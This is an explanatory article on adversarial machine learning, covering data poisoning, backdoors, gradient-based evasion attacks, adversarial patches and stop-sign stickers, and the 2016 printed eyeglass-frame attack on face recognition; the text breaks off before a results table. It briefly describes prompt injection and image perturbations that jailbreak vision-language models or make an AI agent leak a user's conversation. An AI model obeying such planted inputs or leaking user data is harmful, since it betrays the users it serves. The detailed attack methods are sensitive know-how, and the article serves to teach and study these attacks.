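# Data poisoning and manipulated inputs: attacks on what AI systems learn from and what they are shown

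## Where false data can enter an AI system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a system learns from, so that the finished system behaves as she wants. In an evasion attack, she leaves the system unchanged and alters an input, such as a photograph or an email, so that the system gives the wrong output. Researchers also study privacy attacks, which aim to extract secrets about the training data or the model rather than change what the model does.

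### Training and inference

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. For a face recognition model, the input is the colour of every pixel in a photograph, and the output might be a score for each person the model can name. The model's parameters, internal numbers that engineers do not set by hand, determine how it turns input into output. A neural network, a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic, can have billions of parameters.

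Training is the stage at which a computer fits the parameters to examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out the standard account. Each example pairs an input x with the right answer y, its label. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output f(x) lies from y, and equals zero when the two agree. Out of a class F of possible functions, for instance all neural networks of one design, training looks for the one with the smallest total loss over the training set:

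f* = the f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A common choice of loss is the squared error, (f(x) − y)².

Nobody can try every function in such a class, so the computer starts from some setting of the parameters and improves it in steps. It uses the gradient to choose the direction of each step. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Moving the parameters a small way against the gradient lowers the loss. Suppose a toy model has one parameter, f(x) = wx, and one example, x = 2 with label 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2(wx − y)x, which is −16, so w should grow. A step of one tenth of that size moves w to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and reduces the error to 0.64.

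Every example changes the parameters in this way, and a false one has as much influence as a true one. If somebody had changed the label in the toy example from 6 to −6, the same step, calculated correctly, would have moved w from 1 to −2.2.

During inference, the trained model receives new inputs and returns outputs. Its parameters now stay fixed, and nothing corrects its mistakes because nobody supplies the right answers. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), points out that one can also take the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input, which gives the direction in which a change to the input alters the output fastest. An attacker can use this gradient to adjust x while w stays fixed, the reverse of what the developer did in training.

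Ordinary machine learning assumes that future inputs will statistically resemble the training examples. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that in spam filtering or fraud detection, someone deliberately changes the data in response to the model. A method that only accounts for data drifting over time does not address this. Training and use are also not always separate stages. Barreno and colleagues describe online learners, which are systems that continue to train on the data they receive in use. Anyone who can send inputs to such a system can also influence its training, and the operator may find it difficult to notice if the attacker works gradually.

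### A door lock, from photographs to the opened door

To build an office door lock that opens for employees' faces, a developer might first gather photographs of several thousand people, partly from public web pages. False data can enter as early as this step, because anyone who can put a picture where the developer collects them may get it into the training set. Each photograph also needs a label stating whose face it shows. Labels may come from the web page or from hired annotators, and a wrong name does damage even if the picture is genuine.

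The developer then trains a neural network, perhaps starting from a model that another company has trained, and using software libraries that other people maintain. Someone who can alter the model file can change its parameters without altering the photographs, and someone who can alter the code can change what training does with them. The finished network turns a face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists.

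At the office, a manager photographs each employee, and the lock stores an embedding of the photograph. This step, called enrolment, changes no parameters, so it is not training, but it determines whom the door admits. If someone enrols a stranger's photograph under an employee's name, the door will open for the stranger even though every component is working as designed.

The next morning, an employee stands in front of the camera. The lock computes a new embedding, compares it with the stored one, and opens if the resulting score exceeds the decision threshold. False data can enter in front of the camera, where a person can hold up a photograph, wear a mask, or put on something like the printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems misidentify their wearers in 2016. It can also enter behind the camera, where someone can replace the camera's data before they reach the model,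 which is called a data injection attack.

Hardly anyone can reach all of these entry points. For example, someone whose web page is used as training data may never see the door lock, and a visitor at the door never sees the training set.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Researchers describe an attack with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The most widely useful vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

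An attacker may want a wrong output of their choosing, which security specialists call an integrity violation, or general failure, which they call an availability breakdown. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that monitors a network for intruders. One attacker wants a particular intrusion to pass as normal traffic, while another causes so many errors that the administrator switches the program off. Biggio and Roli further separate attacks that seek any wrong output from those that seek a specific one. In face recognition, the first kind is called dodging, where the system recognises the attacker as someone else or as no one. The second is impersonation, where it recognises the attacker as one particular other person. Impersonation could get an attacker through a locked door, and dodging could help someone avoid a surveillance system that is looking for them.

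Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the design but not the parameters. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues defend using it to test systems against the worst case. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the classifier and the adversary knew everything relevant about each other, and conceded that this was unlikely in practice.

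Still, secrecy offers only limited protection. Biggio and Roli point out that someone attacking an image recogniser as a black box already knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures the developer used. The attacker can train a substitute model on similar pictures, develop the attack against that model, and then try it on the real target.

Vassilev and colleagues list six entries under attacker capability for predictive systems, which classify or score their inputs. An attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or test data, which is their term for the inputs at inference. The attacker may also have query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive outputs. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. Poisoning under that restriction is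 called clean-label poisoning, because every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct. The table shows what each of the main attacks requires.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Who chooses the labels of poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, white-box | Test data, with knowledge of the model | Does not apply |
| Evasion, black-box | Test data, usually with query access | Does not apply |
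| Ordinary data poisoning | Training data | The attacker |
| Clean-label poisoning | Training data | Someone else |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data and test data, or source code | The attacker |
| Clean-label backdoor | Training data and test data | Someone else |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters | Does not apply |

A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen sign, called the trigger. The attacker needs control of both the training data and the input at inference, because the trigger has to appear in both. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature has this double requirement. They add that control of the source code can serve instead, particularly where the model's owner pays an outside firm to do the training. Controlling the input can be as simple as wearing a pair of glasses, if the glasses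 are the trigger.

An attacker's capability also depends on how much she can change. Biggio and Roli describe her task as an optimisation problem in which she picks, from the set of changes open to her, the one that best achieves her goal given what she knows. Limits on that set might include how far she can move each pixel or how many photographs she can add to a training set. Her own purposes also limit it. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not change an email so much that it stops selling his product. A claim that a model resists attack therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes the testers allowed. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a model's accuracy as the permitted change grows, since a model that does better on untouched data may do worse under attack.

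For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues keep control of training data, control of the model and query access from the list. They add resource control, which is control over the documents and web pages that a system reads while it works. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, so it can treat text that an attacker has placed in a web page as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection and, despite the similar name, is unrelated to data injection behind a camera.

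### Degrees of access

Direct access is the power to change the data themselves, rather than the things in the world that the data record. People can have more or less of it. An insider at the developer's firm who edits the training set has a lot, since she can choose both pictures and labels and can see what surrounds them. A user who uploads a photograph to a website controls every pixel of one input file, but nothing in the training set. The person at the office door controls only her own appearance, which the camera turns into data.

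An attacker who can only change what the camera sees has much less control than one who can edit the image file. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack in the physical world has to survive changes in distance, angle and lighting, as well as the limitations of the camera. The attacker also cannot reach most of the picture. Biggio and Roli represent this limit by giving each pixel a lower and an upper bound. For a pixel in the background, both bounds equal its original value, so the attack cannot change it. An attack that works on image files may therefore fail against a camera at a door, and an experiment on files alone cannot show whether it will.

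Access to training varies in the same way. Someone who posts pictures online and waits for a developer to collect them has far less control than the insider. She may have no say over the labels, and she cannot be sure that anyone will use the pictures.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The field grew largely out of work on spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described how spammers evaded filters by adding "non-spam" words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and they analysed this as a game between classifier and adversary. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues published a broad taxonomy that covered attacks on both training and finished classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to the same year; it targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Many early evasion attacks targeted linear classifiers, which add up a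 weight for each word, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist such attacks. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study of malicious PDF files by Šrndić and Laskov, whose most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious examples against one nonlinear classifier. That same year, Biggio and his co-workers developed a stronger attack that used the gradient to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. Szegedy and colleagues independently arrived at a similar method in 2013, while trying to understand what image recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but found that changes people could barely see were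 enough.

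## How a manipulated input is computed

An attacker who wants to evade a finished model reverses the developer's procedure: she holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, usually so that the loss rises. Write δ for the perturbation, the change that she adds to an input x with the correct label y. Her problem is then:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

This attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer will do. Dodging a face recognition system is an example. To impersonate someone, the attacker needs one particular wrong answer t, so she looks for a low loss on that answer instead:

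minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), t) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* that high success rates are harder to reach with a targeted attack.

The number ε is the perturbation limit. Without one, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and the answer "dog" would be correct. The limit in these formulas applies to each pixel separately and is called a max-norm or ℓ∞ limit. Other experiments limit the Euclidean length √(Σδᵢ²), which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest change very little. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) supports the max-norm limit on the grounds that digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards differences below 1/255 of the range, and that a sensible classifier should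 not react to differences that small.

Most experiments allow more than that. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They noted that an attacker with a limit above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. The limit is a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person", and they left better measures of similarity to later research.

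### From a slow search to a single step

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem the other way round. They fixed the wrong answer and minimised the change:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that f(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they combined the two aims in one sum, c‖δ‖ + ℓ(f(x + δ), t), and minimised that. The number c sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. They searched for a value of c at which the network labelled the picture t after only a small change.

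With this method, researchers made AlexNet, a prominent image recognition network of the time, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. Random noise causes far fewer errors than calculated changes. For two small networks that read digits, calculated changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel caused an error on every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none.

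The search was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with hardly any influence moves as far as an important one. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the targeted version, in which the attacker uses the loss on the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

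On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25, the method raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9 per cent. A neural network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, which people can still read easily, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 per cent.

### A worked example

A linear scorer shows why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the scorer multiplies each of an input's 10,000 values by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. A clean input gets a total score of −3, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability of about 0.05 that the input belongs to the class in question.

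The attacker now changes each input by 0.02, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to the score, but all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction, so together they add 10,000 × 0.0004 = 4. The score becomes +1 and the probability rises to 0.73.

If she had chosen the direction of each move by tossing a coin, most of the moves would have cancelled out. The typical change in the score would then be 0.0004 × √10,000 = 0.04, a hundredth of the change the calculated perturbation produces. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score can shift by εmn. A scorer with only 100 inputs and the same weights would therefore shift by at most 0.04. Photographs contain many thousands of pixel values, so small changes to each can add up to a large shift in the score.

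### Many small steps

For a linear scorer, the one-step method finds the best possible perturbation. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at the start may be a poor one further along. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the error rate on one-step examples stayed at about 63 to 69 per cent as the limit on the perturbation increased sixteenfold, from 2 to 32.

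The iterated form takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and rises at every step would reach 110 after five steps, and the projection puts it back to 108. The attacker can also start from several random points within the limit and keep the best result.

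The difference is clearest on networks hardened by training on adversarial examples. One such network, trained on CIFAR-10 by Mądry and colleagues, classified 87.3 per cent of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of the iterated attack, and 45.8 per cent under twenty. All of these attacks had the same limit on how much they could change an image, so testing with the one-step method alone would have overstated the network's resistance by about ten percentage points.

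To test how much better a stronger attack could do, Mądry and colleagues restarted the iterated attack 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiments do not prove this, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there might be perturbations with much higher losses that gradient-based attacks do not find.

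### Why such inputs exist

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but lie close to every ordinary picture, as fractions lie close to every number on a line. Goodfellow and colleagues instead found that adversarial examples filled whole regions. When they moved an image of a digit steadily in the direction of the gradient's sign, the model's answer became wrong and then stayed wrong over a wide range.

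"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the vulnerability to many small effects adding up, as in the worked example. This happens in nearly linear functions, and engineers build neural networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easier to train. The success of the one-step method, which treats the network as linear, supports this explanation. So does a comparison with radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near particular points. One such network still misclassified 55.4 per cent of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, these networks generalise poorly to new pictures, which limits their use as a remedy.

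This explanation cannot be right in its strict form, which assumes that the network applies the same linear function to a picture and its adversarial version. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they apply different linear functions in different regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that moving in the direction of the attack crossed more regions than moving in a random direction. Small effects can still add up across many regions if the function keeps rising overall, but the finding removes the simplest reason to expect this in a deep network.

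Neither argument explains why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the weights pick up real patterns that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image x into a number. If the two possible labels y are −1 and +1, a feature is useful when y·φ(x) is positive on average, because it then helps to predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker alters each image, within her limit, to make the product as low as possible. A feature that is useful but not robust predicts well on ordinary images, but small perturbations can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

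To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might perturb a picture of a cat slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, then label it "dog", although people would still see a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. When they chose the false labels at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

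The perturbations could also have slightly altered visible features, and the network could have learned from those. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh, who found only a small amount of this leakage. They also ran a version in which all the images in a class received the same false label, for example with all cats labelled as dogs. A network that relied on visible features would then do worse than chance on the real test, but the network still reached 43.7 per cent. Another network could not have learned to classify ordinary photographs from the perturbations if they were meaningless glitches of one network.

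Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, since they appear to be blind spots of a particular set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than strange artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that truly useful features should also let a network learn good general representations of images.

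The two main explanations are compatible. A network puts weight on details that people ignore because those details contain predictive but fragile patterns, and small changes to many such details can add up and outweigh everything visible in the picture.

### Large changes in a small area

An attacker can concentrate her change in a small part of the picture instead of spreading it over the whole. In the linear scorer above, she could leave 9,600 inputs alone and move the other 400 by 0.5 each. This adds 0.5 × 400 × 0.02 = 4 to the score, the same as before. A patch attack does this. The patch is easy to see, but the attacker can print it and place it in a scene.

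Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a patch that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. They chose the patch p to maximise an average:

maximise over p the average of log P(t | A(p, x, l, s))

The function A applies a transformation s, which is a rotation or change of size, to the patch and pastes it into an image x at location l. P(t | …) is the probability that the network assigns to the target label t. Because the average runs over many images, locations and transformations, the patch cannot depend on any one background. Brown and colleagues printed a patch with the target "toaster" and laid it on a table beside a banana. The network classified the scene as a banana with 97 per cent confidence before they added the patch, and as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence afterwards.

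They also pasted a photograph of a real toaster into test images, and it fooled the networks far less often than the patch did. They argued that an image classifier must give a single label to a scene that may contain several objects, so it learns to find the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected a system that labels each object separately to call the patch a toaster and still recognise the banana. They also tried a printed patch, without adjusting its colours for printing, on another company's phone app. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

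In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on an existing stop sign to make a classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. They restricted the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign and optimised it over photographs taken at various distances and angles, and over artificial changes in brightness and position. They tested the stickers on two classifiers they had built, one from a dataset of US signs and the other mostly from German signs.

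| Test of the stickers | US-sign classifier read a speed limit | German-sign classifier read a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 15 fixed positions, cropped by hand | 100% | 80% |
| Video frames from an approaching car, cropped by hand | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Photographs with partly random cropping | 70% | 60% |

Cropping matters because a classifier receives a picture of a sign already cut out of the scene. A car needs a detector, which both finds and names the sign. Lu and colleagues found that the same stickers did not fool detectors in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a result that *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also reports. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could attack a detector.

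Complete commercial systems add further obstacles. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured published attacks against such systems. Some succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the attacks did not carry over well to others, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. The study gives as one likely reason a common design called spatial memorisation, in which the system remembers a sign it has already detected. An attack that hides the sign in most video frames can still fail, because the system needs only a few clear frames to detect it. The percentages in the table count individual frames, so they do not account for this memory.

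### Attacking a model from outside

Calculating a gradient directly requires the model's parameters. An attacker without them can either compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they also fool the target, or send the target queries to learn about it.

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer in their first experiments. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations that fooled the first network on every test image gave the second an error rate of only 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to an average size of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise of that size. A perturbation just large enough to fool the substitute may therefore fail on another network, and a larger one has a better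 chance of fooling both.

Both explanations of adversarial examples predict that they will transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that harms one model will harm another. Ilyas and colleagues argued that models learn the same fragile features because those features are in the data. They supported this by training five network designs on perturbed, relabelled images made with a single original network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

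The attack's success depends on which substitute network is used to compute it. The seven-step attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network to 50.0 per cent when it used the network's own gradients, and to 64.2 per cent when it used those of a separately trained copy hardened in the same way. When it used a copy with ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0 per cent, almost the same as on untouched images.

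An attacker who can query the target can measure the gradient instead of guessing it. If the target returns a numerical score, she can raise one input value by a small amount h and divide the change in score by h. For the linear scorer, one query for the original input and 10,000 for the altered ones would reveal every weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a neural network's gradient changes after each step, so this method would take about 150,000 queries per step. She can use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once and accepting a rougher estimate.

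The attacker's task is harder if the system returns only a decision. A door lock that reports only "open" or "closed" gives the same result for nearly all small changes, so she learns something only when her input is close to the decision threshold. The operator may also notice thousands of failed attempts. Wei and colleagues describe a way to combine the two routes, in which the attacker sends inputs to the target, records its answers, and trains a substitute model on these pairs. She can then compute her perturbation on the substitute without further queries.

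### Models that read both images and text

Vision-language models accept images and text and reply in text. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model can process alongside words. The encoder's calculations also have gradients, so an attacker can apply the same methods with a sentence as the target instead of a class label. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks. Some perturb an image so that the model produces text the attacker chose. Others push the image's numerical representation towards that of an unrelated text, so that the model describes something that is not in the image. Qi and colleagues optimised a single image that led a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

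These attacks can do more damage than causing a wrong label. Li and colleagues cite one in which a subtle perturbation caused an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a user's behalf, to leak the user's conversation. An attacker may need access to only part of the system. The survey's list of representative attacks runs to 2025 and includes methods designed to transfer between models. It gives the capabilities each attack assumes but not its success rate, so it provides no estimate of how well image perturbations work against the vision-language models in use in 2026.

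## The eyeglass-frame attack of 2016

Many early evasion attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the data a model receives, as a spammer can edit an email, but someone facing a camera can only change how they look. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tested whether that is enough to mislead a face recognition system. They calculated a colour pattern, printed it, attached it to the front of a pair of glasses and wore them in front of a camera. The networks usually misidentified the wearers, in several cases as a specific person the researchers had chosen beforehand.

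*Accessorize to a Crime* appeared in October 2016 at a computer security conference that accepted 137 of 831 submissions. A computer adjusted the colours of the eyeglass frames step by step, following the facial recognition network's gradient, until the network produced the output the researchers wanted. The resulting pattern contains no part of anyone's face, although Schneier (2016), in *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems*, wrote on his security blog that the glasses carried elements of other people's faces.

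### What the attacker knows and controls

In this threat model, the attacker acts after training and cannot add false examples to the training set or change the model's parameters. She has white-box knowledge of the network and knows how it represents images, but at the camera she can control only her own appearance.

Sharif and colleagues studied both dodging and impersonation. They expected dodging to be easier, and pointed out that people with no criminal purpose might use it to protect their privacy. As examples of impersonation, they described a person unlocking someone else's laptop and an attacker misleading the police by having surveillance systems in distant cities "detect" her at the same time. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still sorts attacks on face recognition into these two kinds.

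Sharif and colleagues wanted an attack that people nearby would not notice, a requirement that earlier work had mostly ignored. Others had already fooled face recognition with 3D-printed masks and with photographs from social networks. Heavy makeup or glasses that shine near-infrared light into the camera could hide a face from a detector. A guard would notice most of these, and a system that checks for a live person can catch many masks and photographs. An inconspicuous attack also lets the attacker claim that the system simply made a mistake. Glasses suit such an attack well because so many people wear them.

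### Why an invisible change fails in print

The researchers first let the attack alter any pixel of the face in a digital photograph. Every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded, and the changes were probably too small for a person to see. Pixels on the face changed by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, with a standard deviation of 0.93.

Nobody can repaint her skin that precisely. Even when Sharif and colleagues put a perturbation on paper, printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen times the size of the perturbation, with a standard deviation of 38.22. They concluded that an attacker who managed to apply such a perturbation would still be unlikely to fool the system.

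This comparison of averages is less decisive than it looks, because small changes can survive printing. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), published a few months earlier, reported that a significant fraction of subtly altered pictures still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) limited the change per pixel to between 2 and 16 levels out of 255 and accounted for printer and camera distortion when calculating that change. The classifier's accuracy on photographs of the prints fell to zero in many cases, although the study calls printing distortion the major obstacle. Small changes probably survive partly because random printing errors partly cancel out, like the coin-toss changes to the linear scorer.

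Those experiments printed the entire picture on flat sheets of paper. A face recognition system photographs a head, and the attacker can attach paper to only a small part of it. The researchers therefore gave up on invisible changes and looked for large ones where people expect to see colour.

### The objective, term by term

The glasses had thick frames in a style opticians sell as "geek" frames. The frames covered about 6.5 per cent of the picture, or roughly 3,300 of the 50,176 pixels the network receives. This is a patch attack, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as using a mask that lets only the frames' pixels change.

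The pattern has to fool the network even after it is printed and when the wearer moves. Sharif and colleagues expressed these requirements as terms in a single sum, which they minimised by gradient descent.

**Fooling the network.** They measured the network's answer with this loss:

ℓ(f(x), c) = −log( e^(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)) )

Here f_c(x) is the probability that the network assigns to person c for the photograph x, and the sum is over everyone the network can recognise. The loss is low when the network assigns c a high probability. For a network that can recognise ten people, the loss is about 1.46 if c is assigned a probability of 1, and 2.46 if someone else is. The attacker minimises the loss for the target t to impersonate t, or maximises it for her own identity to dodge recognition.

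**Working on more than one photograph.** The wearer's expression and the angle of her head change slightly from one photograph to the next. The researchers therefore took a set X of photographs of the wearer and looked for one pattern δ that worked on all of them:

minimise Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), t) over all photographs x in X

Glasses also slip on the nose, so at every step of the calculation the computer randomly moved the frames by up to a few pixels and tilted them by up to a few degrees.

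**Smoothness.** Left alone, the calculation may well produce something like coloured static, with neighbouring pixels of very different colours. A camera cannot record such sharp differences accurately, and the result looks nothing like an ordinary object. The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbours:

TV(δ) = Σ √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

The letters i and j give a pixel's row and column. A frame of one solid colour has a total variation of zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if the brightness rises by 0.01 from each pixel to the next along a row, each pixel adds 0.01. In a checkerboard of black and white pixels on the same scale, each pixel adds √2, about 1.41. Minimising this term favours patches of colour that blend into each other. Designers of physical attacks now use the term widely, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches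 Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025).

**Printable colours.** A printer can produce only some of the colours that a file can specify. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the colours in the photograph to a small representative set P. They then gave each pixel colour q a non-printability score:

NPS(q) = the product of |q − p| over all colours p in P

A pixel's score is the product of its distances from each printable colour, so a pixel of a printable colour scores zero. If a printer could produce only three shades of grey, with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of brightness 0.5 would score 0. A pixel of 0.9 would score 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028, and pure white would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The score of a pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so the researchers recorded how each requested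 colour came out and requested whichever one would print closest to the colour they wanted.

The complete problem for impersonation is:

minimise Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + κ₁ · TV(δ) + κ₂ · NPS(δ)

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability matter relative to fooling the network. Each calculation took up to about 4.4 hours on a laptop, which left little time to try other values. Printing a pair of frames cost about 22 US cents.

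Sharif and colleagues did not report any runs that left out one of the terms, so the 2016 results do not show how much each contributes. Later work by the same four researchers provides evidence for the colour term. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) mainly tested frames that a neural network had generated, but it also included a statistical analysis of all the photographs from its physical tests. With other factors held equal, the odds of fooling a network were about a third as high for the least printable frames as for the most printable.

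### The networks and the wearers

Sharif and colleagues needed targets that recognised faces well, so they began with a 39-layer network that Parkhi and colleagues had trained on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. It reached 98.95 per cent on a standard test of face recognition, which the researchers described as better than human performance.

That network was unsuitable for tests with real glasses because it had not been trained to recognise the people who would wear them. It would give them wrong names even without the glasses, so a test of dodging would be meaningless. The researchers therefore built two more networks from the first one. They kept its first 37 layers, which turn a face into a list of features, and trained a new final part on about 40 photographs per person. One new network recognised ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other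 recognised 143 people, including 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. On photographs held back for testing, the two networks were right 97.43 and 96.75 per cent of the time, respectively.

All three networks give a probability for each name on a fixed list and choose one name, unlike the office lock described earlier, which compares embeddings.

The three wearers were Lujo Bauer, Sruti Bhagavatula and Mahmood Sharif, all authors of the study. The fourth author, Michael Reiter, lived too far away to take part. The researchers took the photographs in a room without exterior windows to avoid large changes in the light. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved slightly. Each person had five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. The first session, without the printed frames, supplied the photographs for the calculation. In the other four,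 the wearer tried dodging and impersonation against the ten-person and the 143-person network. The researchers drew the impersonation targets at random.

### What the frames achieved

Before printing any frames, Sharif and colleagues tested them digitally by pasting them into photographs. Dodging succeeded in every attempt against all three networks. Impersonation always succeeded against the two smaller networks and in 91.67 per cent of attempts against the one trained to recognise 2,622 people. They suggested that in a network with so many identities, other people may lie "between" the attacker and the target, so that a pattern has to get past several other identities before it reaches the target's.

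The next table gives the results with real glasses. Each percentage is a share of the photographs from one session. The "above threshold" column includes only impersonations in which the target's probability exceeded the decision threshold, 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the other.

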